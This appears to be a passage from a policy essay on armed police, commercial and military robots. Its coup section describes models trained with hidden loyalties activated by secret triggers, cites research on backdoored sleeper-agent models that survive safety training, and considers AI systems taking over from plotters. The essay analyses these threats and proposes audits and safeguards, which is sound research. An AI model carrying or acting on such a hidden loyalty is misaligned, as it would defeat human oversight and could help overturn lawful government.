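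The last row is harder to judge. In defence, the government buys the robots and can impose conditions on the developer, as Anthropic found. That reduces the danger of a company running its own foreign policy, but increases the danger from an executive branch that no legislature or court can restrain. With civilian robots, the developer usually makes the daily decisions, and the worry is that no public body will overrule it in time.

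Two of the differences, the presence of an enemy and the danger of stopping a robot, come from war itself. The other four come largely from law and politics. A legislature could let foreign victims sue, demand classified accident reports, or decide for itself what a supplier may refuse to do.

### Police robots

On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas and then took cover in a college car park. After hours of negotiation, the police attached a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and detonated it within a few feet of him (KERA News, 2018). Experts told The Texas Tribune (2016) that American police had never used a robot to kill before.

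The robot was not autonomous, because officers steered it and set off the bomb. There was also no responsibility gap, because the police chief, David Brown, had asked his team for a plan and defended it in public, saying that the choice "wasn't an ethical dilemma" for him. But the robot changed the justification for killing. An officer who walks towards a gunman may have to shoot to save his own life. Because the police sent a robot instead, they had to rely on the danger to other people, and a critic could ask whether they might have kept the building surrounded and waited.

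Outsiders have had trouble answering that. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that a grand jury must examine every police shooting in Dallas. The grand jury in this case declined to bring charges, more than a year after the attack. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *No charges for Dallas officers who killed sniper during rally* reports that officials withheld evidence, including ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations.

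The Dallas case therefore falls between the two columns of the table. Residents could vote for the council that oversaw the police, and halting the robot would have had little downside. But the police faced an armed opponent, kept much of the evidence secret, and used a machine with a military history. Fortune (2016) reported that the robot was probably one of two models that the armed forces had used against bombs, neither of them meant for use against people.

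San Francisco debated the same use before any robot had killed anyone there. A 2021 state law requires California police to get elected officials' approval for military equipment. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for an equipment policy that would have allowed robots to use lethal force in extreme circumstances. The police department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) called such force a last resort and thanked the city for its "overwhelming support".

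A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself and voted unanimously to ban such use, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). The ban was only "for now", according to OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022), because the board sent the question back to a committee and could still allow limited exceptions. Residents were able to get the decision reversed because the law had forced the police to ask in public. It is hard to imagine them doing the same within a week for a classified weapon.

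ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* argues that robots make lethal force more likely because they let officers kill impersonally and from a distance. It also says the city's police were 9.7 times as likely to kill Black people as white people between 2013 and 2021, and expects robots to make this disparity worse. Distance might also make lethal force less likely, since an officer who is not in danger has time to wait. The Dallas police's use of a robot to deliver a bomb is a single case, so it can't show which effect is larger.

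Elsewhere the rules are patchy. North Dakota, for example, passed a law in 2015 that forbids police to put lethal weapons on drones, though it permits less lethal ones. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, therefore goes slightly too far in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026) when he writes that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. But he is right that many places rely on police restraint. New York's police ban armed robots by their own policy, which they could change. Council member Jennifer Gutierrez proposed in April 2026 to turn the ban into law, but CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reports that her bill leaves out drones.

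Legislators in other states have had mixed success. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* reports that both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a bill against weaponised robots in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it would have restricted the police too much. In Massachusetts, the House voted 155–1 for a bill that would ban making, selling or using armed robots, let victims sue, and require police to report on how they use robots. The bill, which was before a Senate committee in June 2026, exempts federal defence work and allows police to use robots in emergencies involving imminent threats, so police could perhaps lawfully repeat what happened in Dallas.

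### Commercial robots with weapons

Anyone who buys a robot dog can try to bolt a gun to it. According to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), six companies promised in October 2022 not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that makes them work: Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said he was worried about people arming commercial robots in makeshift ways. The Robot Report noted that videos had shown some of the signatories' products turned into weapons.

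The companies promised only that they would not help others arm the robots and would try to stop their customers from doing so. *Not Weaponizing Robots* (Liarokapis, 2022) explains that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. Companies that had not signed could still sell armed robots. Within two months, a Chinese company had produced a robot dog that a drone could drop into place, carrying on its back what Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) calls a "drum-fed machine gun". In 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying a rifle in exercises with Cambodia. Mondaq mentions Americans who sell robots with flamethrowers.

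Some companies have also become less willing to restrict their customers. Skydio, a large supplier of drones to American police, did not sign the 2022 letter, but many people believed it would stop the military from arming its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said it had been wrong to give that impression and called such bans "ultimately misguided". Bry was talking about armies, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, a reprint of an article by Guariglia, argues that whether the police arm drones also depends more on companies' principles than on law.

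A seller's pledge does not bind the buyer, who has the robot. *Trump Is Adding Terrifying Robotic Technology to His Arsenal Against Americans* (Lawrence, 2026), a newsletter article fiercely hostile to the administration, says that the American immigration agency ICE planned to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot robots and warns that ICE could mount firearms on them. Spot can carry 30.9 pounds, but that doesn't show that anyone intends it to carry a gun. If ICE did arm one, Boston Dynamics would have to choose between complaining and trying to disable it.

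Disabling it would require the same remote access that worried Ruter about its buses. A company could therefore keep its promise more reliably by holding more control over robots it has sold, but it would be odd for the public to want that. Another weakness is that Unitree's good intentions, if it had them, would not have stopped a stranger from using the undocumented service in its Go1. A law that punishes the person who fits the weapon avoids both problems, at least for private buyers. Boston Dynamics testified for the Massachusetts bill in 2025. It also has a commercial interest, since fewer people will want a robot dog at work if they associate it with machine guns.

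### Rulers who need fewer people

A ruler who wants to arrest a parliament needs people to do it, and they may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. In South Korea in December 2024, many of the soldiers President Yoon Suk Yeol sent to the National Assembly held back, and its members voted against his martial law within hours.

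Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, and two colleagues think that AI could remove this check. Interviewed by Filan (2025), in *46*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Davidson began with how coups work without AI. The argument of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, applied to robots, runs roughly as follows:

1. A small group that wants to seize power, or to keep it unlawfully, needs many others to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials.
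2. Those people can refuse, delay or reveal the plan, and this often prevents or defeats the attempt.
3. AI systems and robots could become able to do most of their work.
4. Whoever builds or commands these systems could make them loyal to one person or a small group.
5. So a small group could take power without the cooperation it needs today.

Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each would obey with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If robots that always obey replace 18 of the commanders' units, only two commanders could refuse, and the chance rises to 0.9², or 81%. Real commanders don't decide independently, because they watch one another. One refusal may lead others to refuse, or nobody may dare to be first. A smaller group can also keep the plot secret more easily.

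The fourth premise covers both open and hidden loyalty. A president might order all armed robots to obey him personally, which people could at least see and oppose. A developer's executives, or an engineer acting alone, might instead train a model to obey a secret signal. The model would behave normally until someone gave the signal, so nobody would notice its loyalty before then, even in tests. The government would install it in drones, and it might then help to train later models and pass the loyalty on.

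Ordinary testing would be nearly useless against a hidden loyalty activated by a secret signal. If the signal is a phrase of six words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, testers could try only a negligible fraction of the 10^24 possible phrases. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write sound code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which shows that a hidden trigger can survive such training. There is no public evidence that any developer has planted a hidden loyalty.

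A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds a danger for the plotters. To use AI for a coup, they would have to trust it with power, and they could hardly use people to keep it in check. If the machines did not share their aims, the plotters would have made it easy for them to take over. This risk might deter a sensible plotter, but people who attempt coups tend to be optimistic about their chances.

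### Batteries, rival forces and clumsy robots

The argument's third premise is its weakest, at least for now. No trained model completed a task on a humanoid robot in the RoboColosseum tests, and no army could replace most of its soldiers with robots like those. Holding a city requires searching houses, guarding prisoners and talking to frightened crowds, which are much harder for a robot than flying to a point and exploding.

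Robots could make a ruler less dependent on soldiers without replacing them all. If cameras and drones did the watching, 1,000 loyal guards might control a district that once required 5,000, and a ruler can choose 1,000 people more carefully than 5,000. The danger therefore grows gradually, well before any robot can do everything a soldier does. Governments also choose their suppliers, software update systems and chains of command years before the machines become good enough to matter.

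Robots also depend on people for electricity, ammunition and spare parts. A Spot robot runs for about 90 minutes before it needs a fresh battery or a charger. If technicians and power workers refuse to help, a robot force will eventually stop. This is a serious obstacle to ruling with robots for years, but less of one to seizing power, because a coup may be over in a day and a strike could take weeks to have an effect. Plotters can also stockpile batteries beforehand. Robots would depend less on people if they learned to maintain one another.

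Rival forces can also stand in the way of a coup. In the United States, for example, state governors normally command the National Guard, and cities and counties run most police departments. A president with a loyal fleet of drones would still face hundreds of thousands of armed people who did not answer to him. These forces offer protection as long as they are independent. If they all bought drones that ran on the same model, one hidden loyalty in that model could disable all the drones at once or turn them to the plotters' side. The plotters also might not have to defeat every rival. Coups often succeed because other units think resistance is hopeless, and robots that never change sides could lead them to think so sooner.

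Human refusal may also never have been a very reliable check. Soldiers have carried out many massacres on orders, and plenty of coups have succeeded without robots. The need for human cooperation makes tyranny harder, but far from impossible. That makes the check robots might remove less valuable, but it still has value, since few people in Seoul would have wanted Yoon's soldiers to obey him without hesitation.

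### What the safeguards would have to guarantee

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to forbid AI systems from helping with coups, to audit them for secret loyalties, and to share access to powerful systems among several independent parties. More traditional safeguards include requiring several people to authorise an action and keeping some essential jobs for humans. All of these measures work only under conditions that are hard to meet.

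| Safeguard | What it would have to guarantee |
|---|---|
| Robots that refuse unlawful orders | The robot can recognise a coup, and nobody can retrain it to obey |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Auditors see the training data and process, and the robots run the version they audited |
| Several suppliers and commands | The systems share no model, update key or network that one group controls |
| More than one person to authorise force or an update | The ruler can't appoint, dismiss or bypass all of them |
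| Essential jobs for humans | The robots can't work for long without those people |

Having the robots themselves refuse orders is the most attractive idea, because it would preserve the check that soldiers provide, but it is also very difficult. An order to close a bridge at dawn looks the same whether the purpose is flood control or keeping legislators away from a vote. Yoon was the lawful commander of the troops he sent. To refuse him, a robot would have had to interpret the South Korean constitution under time pressure, and an army would reasonably hesitate to buy a weapon that did so. A narrower rule might be easier to enforce, such as one that prevents armed robots from entering the grounds of the legislature unless its speaker also authorises it.

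Audits have to find a trigger that someone has hidden on purpose, so observing the robot's behaviour won't be enough. Auditors would also need to know who changed the training data and when. Using several suppliers limits the harm that any disloyal one can do, but it means there are more suppliers to watch.

Keeping essential jobs for humans is the simplest of these safeguards and probably the most robust today. If only people can load a drone's ammunition, they can refuse to load it. But armies buy robots for speed and savings, and this safeguard gives up some of both. An army that keeps it may also fear another army that doesn't. It can't look to a treaty for reassurance, because the Geneva conference in November 2026 did not produce one.

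### Shared parts, models and suppliers

Defence and civilian robots are easier to tell apart in law than by their parts. A small attack drone may contain the same motors, batteries, cameras and radio parts as one that films weddings. A law that controls finished weapons does little to stop someone from buying the parts separately and assembling them.

If a hospital robot and an armed drone take their decisions from the same general-purpose model, they may have the same blind spots and hidden triggers. If the hospital discovered a fault and reported it to a regulator, the army could then check its drones. An army that found the fault first would be less likely to disclose it. It might classify the fault to stop an enemy from exploiting it, which would leave the hospital's patients at risk.

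When a company supplies both military and civilian customers, a decision made for one market can affect the other. Skydio sells to police and armies, so a change in its attitude towards military customers may affect what police can buy. In 2026 the American senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer proposed barring federal agencies from buying ground robots made by companies tied to foreign adversaries such as China, partly for fear of hidden remote access. According to Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*, the ban would also cover robots bought with federal grants, but not those bought by consumers or private companies. A city police department could presumably still use its own money to buy a Unitree robot with the same software as one the federal government had refused.
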